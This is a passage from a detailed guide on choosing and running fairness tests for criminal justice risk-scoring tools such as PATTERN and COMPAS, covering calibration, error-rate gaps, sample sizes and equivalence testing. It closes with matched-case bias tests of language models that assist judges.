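Calibration also has a weakness, because a developer can achieve it by discarding information. Suppose a court detains anyone with a risk of 25% or more. Of 100 defendants from one neighbourhood, 50 have a 10% risk and 50 have a 50% risk. If the tool uses their full records, the court detains only the 50 high-risk defendants. If the tool uses only their neighbourhood, it gives all 100 the average score of 30%, and the court detains everyone. That score is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 would reoffend if released, but the court has jailed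 50 people with a 10% risk.

In a talk summary in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel therefore calls calibration desirable but says it gives little guarantee of equitable decisions. A tester who relies on calibration should also compare AUCs between groups. In this example, the AUC within the neighbourhood would be 0.5, no better than chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports a different objection from Hu. Unless a score predicts perfectly, one that is calibrated for Black and white people will be miscalibrated for some other pair of groups, so it won't mean the same thing for everybody. This is a good reason to list the groups before the test, but a weaker reason to give up on calibration, since most people care far more about race and sex than about arbitrary groupings.

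### Why PATTERN's reviewers put differential prediction first

The National Institute of Justice calls differential prediction its "leading concern" about PATTERN. Among men with equal scores on the general tool, the reoffending rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for Black men than for white men, and 12.5 points higher for Native American men.

The review gives several reasons for putting this measure first:

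- It reflects the current emphasis in research on risk tools.
- The method comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a professional code for test developers.
- Groups may really differ in risk, so an accurate tool can put them in different categories, but an unbiased tool should predict similarly for all of them.
- According to Goel and co-authors, whom the review quotes, gaps in false positive rates often reflect the populations more than any bias in the algorithm.

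The distinction between a real difference in risk and a difference in prediction is the best of these reasons. It also fits the First Step Act, which requires comparing similarly classified prisoners. The field's emphasis is weak support, because researchers can share a habit without justifying it.

Even if Black and white men in the same PATTERN category reoffended at the same rate, Black men would still have a much higher false positive rate than white men. A reviewer who checked only for differential prediction could pass a tool with that gap.

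### Who bears the mistakes

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive accuracy concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the official should do. She imagines a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. If Bill is suing John, the juror should find John liable, but if the state is prosecuting John, she should acquit him. Her belief is the same in both trials, but the harm a mistake would do is different. The jurist William Blackstone expressed this concern by saying that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer.

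Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the FPR to the FNR in each group, as a sign of how a system trades one mistake against the other. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. For PATTERN's general tool for men, it is about 1.8 and 0.5. On the face of it, both tools trade more false alarms for fewer missed reoffenders when the person is Black. A jury would obviously be discriminating if it convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities but white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt.

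Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. The ratio depends on who enters the system as well as on the rule it applies, so it would change if police arrested the first 100 people they met. She treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness and to check whether the data overstate one group's offending. Hedden's argument does not refute this modest version of her view, because he also accepts that error gaps can be evidence of unfairness.

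Other philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey tie fairness more closely to social disadvantage. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Grant points out that a poor person who will not reoffend may be unable to show it, because he lives on the same streets as people who will. This is the best answer to the infra-marginality argument. Hedden's Room B is full of close calls by luck, but real people can be close calls because nobody recorded the facts that would have distinguished them from others.

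Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, opposes equalising error rates because doing so usually requires different cut-points for different groups, such as 15% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. A man with a 20% risk would then be classed as high risk if he were white but not if he were Black. Mayson also calls the demand for equal error rates incoherent, because it sorts people by what they will do later, which nobody knows at the hearing. This is a fair objection to using outcomes to set cut-points, but it is weaker against an audit, because the auditor knows the outcomes.

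Mayson's practical objection is harder to answer. She cites an analysis of the Broward County data that equalised false positive rates without detaining more people. It estimated that violent crime would rise by 7% and that 17% of the people detained would be low risk. She warns that the added harm from such errors could fall mostly on Black communities.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. As the encyclopedia explains, he wants decision-makers to give equal weight to the harm that errors cause in each group, but he does not insist on one cut-point for everyone. If excessive bail does more damage to people who are already disadvantaged, that can justify a different cut-point for them.

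### Whether prediction should lead to detention at all

Mayson's own proposal starts from the claim that all prediction reflects the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the old data, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people, and a judge's intuition will probably be no more equal. She would change how the state responds to a high score. The state should not use a risk to justify coercion if the data cannot measure that risk without racial distortion. For other risks, the usual response should be support, such as housing, treatment or help finding work, with detention only for the few people who pose an acute threat. A higher FPR for Black defendants would then matter much less.

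This restraint has some precedent. Mayson reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. "Focused deterrence" is also a cautionary example. This style of policing pairs offers of help with threats of punishment for people at high risk of violence, but Mayson notes that the help tends to be neglected in practice.

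Huq, a legal scholar, would ask whether a policy harms a minority group more than it benefits that group. Error rates alone may not show the size of that harm. The published figures imply that PATTERN's general tool gave a high rating to about 3,000 Black men and 1,200 white men who did not reoffend, though the sample had only about a third more Black men than white men. An error table leaves out the benefits, such as crimes prevented.

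Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, makes the related complaint that most definitions of algorithmic bias encode the interests of the decision-maker. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. Huq and Kasy ask the more important question, but answering it requires a study of how the tool affected people. Until someone does that study, a tester can at least report the number of people and the days of liberty lost in each group, alongside the rates.

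### What US constitutional law adds

US courts demand more justification for some kinds of unequal treatment than for others. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect these levels of scrutiny with technical measures of fairness.

| Level of scrutiny | Traits | What the government must show | Use of the trait in risk tools |
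|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Race, national origin | Its policy is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest | Consensus against |
| Intermediate | Sex | Its policy is substantially related to an important interest | Disputed: *Loomis* accepted it, but New Jersey bars release recommendations that discriminate by gender |
| Rational basis | Age, disability | Its policy has a rational connection to a legitimate interest | Age disputed: a New York statute requires it for sex offenders, but Illinois rules leave it out |

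Nguyen and colleagues sort fairness measures into three kinds: leaving a trait out of the tool, achieving equal results between groups, and giving similar individuals similar results. They propose requiring more of these measures for traits that warrant more scrutiny. If a trait warrants some scrutiny, the tool must leave it out of its inputs. If it warrants more, the tool must also pass a test of equal results between groups. If it warrants the most, the tester must also ignore the trait when judging whether two people are similar. If people agree that a tool may use age, for example, testers don't have to check for equal results between age groups.

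The paper stresses that nobody has validated this order. The order could still help a tester decide which groups to examine first, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Hedden and Hellman, because calibration and equal error rates both compare results between groups. The paper also reads the case law generously. In *Washington v. Davis*, the Supreme Court called unequal impact "not irrelevant", but the claimants needed more than unequal impact to win.

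The case law is clearer about remedies. Setting cut-points of 15% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants would openly classify people by race, and the Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to every racial classification by government. A US agency that prioritises equal error rates will therefore struggle to achieve them through separate cut-points, the most direct method. Hellman thinks the law allows more uses of race than developers assume, such as using it to work out which other facts predict reoffending.

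### A procedure for choosing

None of these arguments supports a single measure for every use of a tool, so the choice has to start from the decision the tool informs. An agency can choose a measure in four steps, before anyone runs the test.

1. **Name the decision and its costs.** The agency writes down what a high rating leads to, what each kind of mistake costs and who pays. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) recommends setting out costs and benefits in this way, then treating the question of who should bear them as one of ethics, policy or law.
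2. **Choose one primary measure, and at least one secondary measure that could contradict it.** Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a useful principle: people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm. If estimated risk is what justifies detention, people with equal risk should fare alike, which favours calibration and a single cut-point. If only a real future offence could justify it, people who would not have offended should fare alike, which favours equal FPRs.
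3. **Set tolerances before seeing results.** The plan states the cut-point, the largest acceptable gap, the smallest group that the test will judge and what happens after a failure. Borrowing the four-fifths rule is a poor shortcut. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls it a crude test that will often flag the wrong practices and miss others.
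4. **Record who chose, when and why.** A statistician can calculate what each option would do but has no special authority to decide how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one offence. For PATTERN, the record shows that the Attorney General changed the general tools' cut-points in April 2022. The review explains why differential prediction comes first, but it does not name the person who made that choice.

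Here is how two agencies might complete the plan. The tolerances are invented.

| | Pretrial detention | Place on a rehabilitation programme |
|---|---|---|
| A high rating leads to | Jail until trial | An offer of a place |
| Worst mistake | Jailing someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble | Refusing someone who goes on to reoffend |
| Primary measure | FPR | FNR |
| Secondary measures | Calibration; number of people held | Calibration; share of each group offered a place |
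| Tolerance | 10 points between any two racial groups | 10 points between any two racial groups |
| After a failure | Check the data, then reconsider the cut-point for everyone and alternatives to jail | Look for missing facts about need, then add places or lower the cut-point |
| Who decides | The court's governing body, after a public hearing | The head of the prison service, after consulting prisoners and staff |

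Suppose both agencies used a tool with the same error rates as PATTERN's general tool for men. The court would find an FPR of 41% for Black men and 19% for white men, a failure that disadvantages Black men. The prison would find a failure that disadvantages white men, because the tool missed 37% of the white men who went on to reoffend and 23% of the Black men who did. The results differ because the agencies use the high rating differently, even though the tool and the data are the same.

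The effect of a calibration error would show a similar reversal, depending on how the tool is used. A tool that overstates Black men's risk hurts them at a bail hearing but moves them up the queue for a programme.

The court could reasonably choose calibration as its primary measure instead. Hedden's argument supports that choice, as does the fact that nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. These missing outcomes also affect calibration, but mainly at high scores, whereas calculating an FPR requires an outcome for everyone. A court that puts the FPR first should therefore report it as a range. It should also investigate a failure before concluding that the tool is biased, because the gap in FPRs between groups may come from the spread of risk within each group.

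The prison has a different problem, because a high risk of reoffending does not show that a programme would help. One man might be likely to reoffend even if he takes the programme, while another with a lower risk score might stay out of prison because he took it. If the prison can estimate who would benefit, it should allocate places on that basis and test whether the estimates are equally reliable for each group.

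## Running the test before a scoring tool is used

After choosing its measures and tolerances, an agency has to collect records, calculate the results and decide whether to use the tool. It can do this in ten steps.

1. Write a test plan and date it.
2. Assemble a local sample that the developer did not use to build the tool.
3. Count the people in each group, with and without the outcome.
4. Measure the tool's accuracy in each group.
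5. Calculate each group's error rates at the cut-point the agency will actually use.
6. Compare outcome rates among people with the same score.
7. Run a differential prediction regression.
8. Compare the tool with current practice and with simpler tools.
9. Run a pilot.
10. Decide whether to go ahead.

A published local study can serve as a template. RTI's *Thurston County WA Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the PSA* (2023), for example, covers predictive validity first, then predictive bias and calibration, and then outcomes for race and sex subgroups.

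### The plan and the sample

Besides the measures and tolerances, the plan should name the records, the groups, the statistical method and the version of the tool. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) sets out a protocol for auditing insurance prices in which auditors settle all these choices before they look at the data. They also store the data with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

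A tool usually performs better on the records its developers used to build it, because the formula partly fits chance patterns in them. An agency that buys a finished tool can test it on its own records, provided the vendor did not train on them. An agency that builds a tool should set aside its most recent cases for the test. If a person has several records, they should all be used either to build the tool or to test it.

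A scoring tool that did well in tests elsewhere still needs a local test. According to a validation study from Yolo County, California, more than 50 jurisdictions have adopted a pretrial tool developed in Ohio, and such tools can lose accuracy outside the place where they were built. Researchers have validated the Public Safety Assessment on over half a million cases nationally. But the University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the county uses it only for felony cases, while other places typically score people charged with misdemeanours too. An earlier study therefore tested it on 10,289 of the county's own cases.

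The test sample must also come from the kind of decision the tool will be used for. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, studied a tool that federal probation officers use, and Lowenkamp advised against using it for sentencing or release without first researching those uses.

Finally, the tester should check that staff enter facts as the developer intended. PATTERN's developers counted prisoners on the waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as not participating. The National Institute of Justice found that the Bureau of Prisons counts them as participants, so some prisoners' real scores differ from those in the validation study.

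### How many people each group needs

The number that matters for a false positive rate (FPR) is the number of people without the outcome, since the rate is a share of them. To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80% power. For FPRs of 30% and 25%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 people per group. If 45% of each group are rearrested, only the other 55% count towards that number, so the tester needs 1,250 ÷ 0.55, or about 2,270 people per group.

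| True FPRs | People without the outcome, per group | Everyone, per group, at a 45% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | 2,270 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 530 |
| 41% and 19% | 65 | 120 |

A few hundred records are enough to reveal a gap as large as PATTERN's but not a moderate one. With 200 people who were not rearrested, an FPR of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 points. If both groups are that small, a test has only about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 30% and 25%. Adding thousands of people to only one group helps little, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the smaller one.

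A false negative rate (FNR) is calculated only from people who had the outcome, and there may be few of them. In PATTERN's data, 5.5% of women were rearrested for a violent offense. At that rate, detecting a difference between FNRs of 30% and 25% would take about 22,700 women in each racial group, but the data contain 5,157 women in total.

Some auditors set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including at least 30 people or cases with the outcome and 30 without. That minimum is reasonable for publishing a figure but far too low for deciding whether a tool is biased, because an error rate of 30% measured on 30 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

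### When "no significant difference" means too little data

In an ordinary significance test, groups are presumed not to differ unless the data provide strong evidence that they do, which a small sample rarely does. In PATTERN's review, the gap between Asian and white women with equal scores was more than twice the gap between Hispanic and white women, but only the Hispanic result was statistically significant, because the data included just 96 Asian women. An agency that treated a lack of significance as evidence of fairness could pass almost any tool by testing it on few enough people.

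Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation, which starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. The tool passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and compares it with the tolerance. The examples below use the 10-point tolerance from the court's invented plan.

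| People without the outcome, per group | Observed FPRs | Gap in points (90% interval) | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% and 25% | 5 (−2 to 12) | No significant difference | Insufficient information |
| 1,250 | 30% and 25% | 5 (2 to 8) | Significant difference | Pass |
| 1,250 | 41% and 19% | 22 (19 to 25) | Significant difference | Fail |

The interval in the first row extends beyond 10 points, so the true gap could be larger than the court allows. A tool with a result of "insufficient information" has not passed, and the plan should specify what happens next, such as adding another year of records or leaving the tool unused for now. The plan should also ensure the test has enough data. If the true gap is 5 points, the test needs about 980 people without the outcome in each group for the tool to have an 80% chance of passing.

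Verdicts with an interval that contains the pass mark can also change when the numerical settings do. *Same Model, Different People* reran audits of the same models under different numerical settings, and 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts with such an interval changed, compared with none of the other 43.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, found similar instability in models trained on the COMPAS data. They split the data at random 20 times and compared how often each group received the favourable prediction. For one small group, a fixed 10-point threshold indicated unfairness in roughly half of the splits. Their own test, which allows for group size, found no significant disparity in any split. This improves on a fixed threshold, but because it is still a significance test, finding no disparity in a small group may only reflect a lack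 of data. Ferrara and colleagues show that some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If 90% of all people receive the unfavourable prediction, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member receives that prediction.

### Estimates for very small groups

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical dataset of 5,000 patients, including 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Analysts often drop groups this small or merge them into "other", which can hide harm to the people in them.

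Herlihy and colleagues estimate each small group's error rate partly from related groups. Suppose a county has records for only 15 Native American women. A regression predicts the tool's error rate for them from its rates for Native American people and for women. The regression also includes a term for Native American women specifically, but a penalty keeps that term close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. In the paper's experiments, this gave considerably more accurate estimates than calculating each small group's rate separately.

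The method could miss a problem that affects only Native American women, because it would pull their estimate towards those of other groups. A tester should publish the raw count and the pooled estimate together, and treat the pooled figure as a best guess.

*SureMap* (2024) presents a method for several users of one model to improve their estimates with summary statistics from each other. Counties with the same pretrial tool could do this without exchanging anyone's file, although differences in policing between counties could still mislead them.

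### Accuracy, errors and calibration by group

The tester first calculates an AUC for each group, with a confidence interval. PATTERN's general tool had an AUC of 0.860 for Asian women and 0.775 for white women, but the interval for Asian women ran from 0.721 to 0.999, so the tool may have ranked them less accurately than white women. An interval can also make an AUC look more reliable than it is. For violent rearrest, the published interval for Asian women is 0.618 to 0.813, although only one of them had been rearrested for violence.

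Error rates should be calculated for the rule that decides what happens to people, which may involve more than one score. A federal prisoner gets extra earned time only if PATTERN's general and violent tools both put him in the lower risk group. The general tool puts 48.0% of men in the higher risk group, but the combined rule puts 52.5% there. A test of the general tool alone would count 1,597 men as lower risk even though the violent tool makes them ineligible for the extra time. The tester should calculate FPRs and FNRs for the combined rule, then for each tool to see where a gap comes from.

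If the cut-point might change, the tester should also report results for the alternatives. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) found bias at some cut-points but not others, and the cut-points that showed bias varied with the measure used.

To check calibration, the tester lists each group's outcome rate at every score, or in bands of scores if there are too few people at each one. Charting these rates is the easiest way to see where two groups diverge. The regression then estimates the size of the difference and tests whether it could be due to chance.

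### The differential prediction regression

The regression predicts the log-odds of rearrest, defined as the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of rearrest. The variable "group" is 1 for members of Group B and 0 for members of Group A, the reference group. The tester runs three models in order.

| Model | Formula for the log-odds | How to read the new coefficient |
|---|---|---|
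| Score only | a + b × score | If b is positive, higher scores go with more rearrests. If b is near zero, the tool does not predict the outcome. |
| Adding group | a + b × score + c × group | If c is negative, Group B is rearrested less often than Group A at the same score, so the tool overstates B's risk relative to A's. If c is positive, it understates it. |
| Adding group times score | a + b × score + c × group + d × group × score | If d is positive, rearrest rises faster with the score in Group B. If d is negative, it rises more slowly. |

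The National Institute of Justice also runs a model with group as the only predictor, which shows the difference in base rates before adjusting for the score.

The last model is needed because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the log-odds are −2.8 + 0.40 × score for Group A and −3.7 + 0.55 × score for Group B.

| Score | Rearrested, Group A | Rearrested, Group B | The tool's error for Group B, relative to A |
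|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 7% | Overstates risk |
| 6 | 40% | 40% | None |
| 7 | 50% | 54% | Understates risk |
| 10 | 77% | 86% | Understates risk |

If there are enough people on both sides of 6, the second model could give a c close to zero and make the tool look unbiased. The third model would show the problem because d would be 0.15.

The meaning of c also changes in the third model. It is now the gap between groups at a score of zero, which is −0.9, but there may be nobody with that score. The tester can avoid this problem by subtracting the cut-point from every score before running the regression. With a cut-point of 7, c becomes 0.15, the gap for people whose scores were just high enough for a high rating.

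Coefficients in log-odds are hard to interpret, so the tester should convert them to percentage points. Software does this by predicting each person's probability twice, once as a member of each group, and averaging the differences. The tester then runs the equivalence test on that average, with a tolerance set in the plan.

This regression can only compare groups. If a tool predicts a 60% rate for people whose real rate is 40%, and the error is the same in both groups, c will be zero. When a tool reports probabilities, the tester also has to compare them directly with the observed rates.

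The usual margins of error are invalid for some regressions in a bias test. Some testers make the score the outcome, to see whether race predicts it after allowing for criminal record. Huang and Hooker point out that a deterministic system always returns the same output for the same facts, so the standard formula, which assumes random variation, does not apply. When they tested 34 Illinois car insurers for rating factors that stood in for race, the standard formula flagged none and a corrected one flagged 16. Differential prediction regressions avoid this error because their outcome, rearrest, is not fixed by the facts in the file.

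### Comparing the tool with what it would replace

A tool that fails a fairness test may still be fairer than the officials who now decide without it. The Partnership on AI lists three baselines: absolute fairness, the fairest result that the available data allow, and current practice. No system is likely to achieve absolute fairness. The other two baselines are more useful because each compares the tool with something the agency could do instead.

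The tester can compare the tool with current practice by holding the number of high ratings constant. If probation officers now place 300 of every 1,000 people under intensive supervision, the tester gives the 300 highest scorers a high rating and compares the tool's error rates with the officers' for each group. Supervision may have prevented some rearrests, which would make the officers' choices look worse than they were. For bail, the result should be a range because the tester doesn't know what detained defendants would have done if released.

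The same method works for a simpler tool, such as a checklist of age and past convictions. If the checklist performs about as well, the agency has little reason to buy something more complicated.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) describes a more formal comparison. The analyst finds an alternative algorithm on one part of the data, then tests on the rest whether it is both fairer and more accurate than the existing one. The margins of error come from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the records. In the paper's application, large gains in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy. A result like that would make it difficult for a vendor to argue that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable.

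### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (March 2026) is the most detailed recent guidance on the decisions around such a test. It is voluntary and covers the process from the first idea to yearly reviews.

| Phase | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation and readiness | Defines the problem, explains why AI would solve it better than the alternatives and checks its own capacity |
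| 2. Classification | Screens for prohibited uses, rates the system's risk and opportunity and records the decision in a memo |
| 3. Procurement | Negotiates a contract with performance standards, fairness requirements, audit rights and a right to terminate |
| 4. Implementation | Puts safeguards in place, runs a pilot and makes a formal go or no-go decision |
| 5. Ongoing management | Monitors the system and reassesses it |

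The screening in the second phase consists of six questions. An agency should not use a system if the answer to any of them is yes, unless it can document that it has removed the problem or fully mitigated the risk. The questions are whether the system:

- makes decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review;
- removes or impairs someone's right to contest or appeal a decision;
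- circumvents legal or constitutional protections;
- tracks or deters people engaged in lawful, constitutionally protected activities;
- selects people by a protected characteristic and creates unjustified discriminatory effects;
- systematically undermines human dignity.

The agency then rates the risk as low or substantial. Any system that influences bail, sentencing, parole or similar decisions is likely to be a substantial risk, and almost every scoring tool used in courts and prisons influences such decisions. The agency also rates the opportunity, meaning the evidence that the system would improve on existing practice at a reasonable cost.

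| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Implement carefully, with all safeguards | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Deploy with basic safeguards | Weigh costs and benefits first |

Buying Cole's tool on the vendor's word alone would fall in the "generally avoid" category for a prison. The prison could proceed if it had good evidence of a benefit, but the head of the agency should give written approval, and experts independent of the vendor and the agency should validate the tool. They should use representative data, compare the tool with alternatives and publish the results.

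Every system also needs a pilot with limited scope and success criteria set in advance. The agency must not deploy a system if the pilot reveals constitutional violations or harms that the agency cannot mitigate. Substantial-risk systems need a full reassessment every year. Any system needs one immediately after a major update, a new use, a performance problem, a new concern about rights or the arrival of a better alternative.

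The framework's main text does not specify which fairness measure to use, how large a gap is acceptable or how many people a test needs. It tells agencies to investigate any differences between demographic groups, but results for small groups nearly always differ by chance. The glossary notes that fairness measures may conflict but gives no method for choosing between them. An agency could complete every checklist and still have no rule for deciding whether a 12-point gap in false positive rates should stop the project.

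The phases are also in an awkward order. The agency must say in the second phase whether the system has unjustified discriminatory effects, but the independent validation that could show this comes in the fourth, after the agency has signed the contract. An agency with historical records should therefore run the statistical test before it signs. An agency that can't do this should have a contract that lets it withdraw without penalty if the tool fails validation.

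A pilot cannot replace that test. A six-month pilot of a prison tool will end long before three-year rearrest figures exist, though it can show whether staff enter facts correctly and how many people in each group get a high rating. A pilot at a bail court, where many cases end within months, can also provide some data on real outcomes.

The final decision should follow the plan. If the tool passes every test, the agency can use it. If it fails, the agency should fix and retest it, or drop it. If there is too little data on some groups, the agency can wait for more or limit the tool to uses that cannot harm those groups.

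### Common failures

A reader who wants to know whether someone else did a test well can look for these signs.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Testing on training data | The developer's AUC is much higher than local results, or the study doesn't say where its test records came from |
| Averages that hide subgroups | Results appear by race and by sex but not by both, or "other" is a large category |
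| The wrong cut-point | The share of people rated high in the study differs from the share in the agency's own records |
| Treating a small sample as a pass | The study reports "no significant difference" without group sizes or confidence intervals |
| Measures picked after the results | There is no dated plan, or the groups and measures change from table to table |

A tool can have the same FPR for two races but different rates for the men or women within them. Suppose 200 men and 100 women of each race were never rearrested. Of these, the tool rated 30% of the white men, 30% of the white women, 40% of the Black men and 10% of the Black women high risk. The FPR would be 30% for both races.

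Software can search for such subgroups automatically, but the results can be wrong. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 people, *FairTree* (2026) found that one method had almost no power to detect moderate differences, while another found differences but raised far too many false alarms. A subgroup found this way is worth investigating, but the tester should confirm the result on new records.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call the last failure in the table "fairness hacking" and distinguish two forms. A tester can keep one measure and add or remove groups, or keep the groups and try different measures, until the result looks right. If a tester compares 20 unrelated groupings at the 5% level, a perfectly fair tool has a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

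That correction can help a vendor who wants to find no bias. Adding pointless comparisons, such as people born in odd and even months, makes the threshold for every real comparison stricter. Equivalence tests remove this incentive if the tool has to pass for every group, because each extra group is another chance to fail. They do not stop a vendor from trying several measures and reporting the best result, which Meding and Hagendorff consider much harder to prevent. A buyer can at least ask for the results of every measure the vendor calculated, and for a test plan dated before the first result.

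## Testing language models that assist judges

The tests described so far need a later outcome, such as rearrest. A language model's summary or draft ruling has no such outcome, so a tester cannot calculate error rates or check calibration. A tester can still change only the group of the person in a case and measure whether the model's answer changes.

Language models are also harder to test because their input is free text. A person's group can show in a name, an address or the grammar of a witness statement, and testers cannot remove it by deleting a column, as they could in a spreadsheet. Answers also vary between runs because the software picks words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but answers can vary even when it is set to zero. Suppliers may also change a model without notice, so a result holds only for the version tested, and courts need to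 retest after updates.

### The matched-case test

The usual method comes from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Adapted for a court, the method has six steps.

1. Write realistic case files, as long and untidy as the ones the court will give the model. Include plenty of close calls, because a clear case will probably get the same ruling under any name.
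2. List the cues to change, such as name, dialect, occupation or sex. Leave out any file in which the law makes that cue relevant.
3. Copy each file once for each cue and change only that cue. Make one more copy with a trivial change, such as a different hobby, to show how much the answers move when nothing important differs.
4. Run every version at least ten times, in separate sessions, with the instructions and settings that the court will use.
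5. Record the ruling, the sentence, the stated reasons and any refusal to answer. Dropping the refusals can hide a difference if the model refuses more often for one group.
6. Compare the versions of each file with each other, average the differences over all files and correct for the number of comparisons.

Suppose a court wants a model to draft bail recommendations. Its testers write 200 files and run each version of a file 10 times. (All numbers in this example are invented.) In one file, the model recommends detention in 4 of 10 runs when the defendant has a typically white name and in 6 of 10 when he has a typically Black one. This gap may be due to chance. If the model ignored names and recommended detention in half of its runs, a gap of two or more runs would still appear about half the time.

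The testers therefore average the gaps over all 200 files. For names, the average gap is 3.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 18. The standard error is 18 ÷ √200 = 1.27, so the gap is 2.36 standard errors from zero. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if names made no difference, is 0.018. The sample size is 200 files, not 2,000 runs, because repeated runs of one file give little information about other files.

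| Cue changed | Average change in detention rate | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's statement, from standard to African American English | +5.1 points | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Occupation, from accountant to warehouse worker | +3.5 points | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Name, from typically white to typically Black | +3.0 points | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Sex, from man to woman | −2.6 points | 0.041 | 0.04 |
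| Volunteering, from a church to a mosque | +1.0 point | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Without correction, four of the five gaps would be significant at the 5% level. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit is 0.01, and only the first two gaps have p-values below it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to 5% of all findings on average. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and the limit for each is 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons. The gap with the largest p-value that meets its limit counts as a finding, as do all gaps with smaller p-values. Here, those are the first three gaps. Whether the gap on names counts as a finding therefore depends on which correction the testers wrote into their plan.

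As with scoring tools, a gap that is not statistically significant does not show that the model is unbiased. If the court tolerates a gap of at most 2 points, the result for names is inconclusive because its 90% interval, 0.9 to 5.1, includes values above and below that limit. The model clearly fails only on dialect, where the whole interval, 2.8 to 7.4, is above the limit. Even a model with no gap would need to be tested on about 700 files to have an 80% chance of passing on names. Running the same files again also reduces noise, but adding new files usually helps more because it also shows whether the gap extends to other kinds of case.

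### Tests of rulings and sentences

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large test of this type. The researchers changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments to produce 177,100 versions. The details covered 65 characteristics, from the defendant's sex and wealth to the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out cases where a detail could lawfully matter, as a defendant's occupation can when the charge is accepting bribes.

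The researchers asked 16 models for sentences and used a regression that compared only versions of the same case. For each model, they counted how many of 96 comparisons were statistically significant. At the 10% level, chance would produce about ten. With the temperature at zero, 14 of 15 models had a higher number of significant results than chance could plausibly explain. That finding assumes the comparisons are independent, but they reuse the same judgments, so it probably overstates the certainty. It also doesn't show how many months a detail added to a sentence.

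When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, the models were generally more lenient towards women. When household registration did, they tended to give rural defendants longer sentences. Research on human judges has found the same patterns. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also had more biases, so a supplier can't show that a model is fair by showing that it matches past judgments. None of the models was close, though, and their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average.

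Changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of judgments, but some of that is ordinary variation between runs, so a test also needs copies with only a trivial change for comparison. Raising the temperature made the answers less consistent and reduced the number of significant biases, so a noisy model can look fairer than a steady one. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the results may not apply to the models courts use now. However, Hu and colleagues found no link between bias and a model's size or release date.

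In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-4o with real judges by repeating an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a mock appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, a legally irrelevant factor. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

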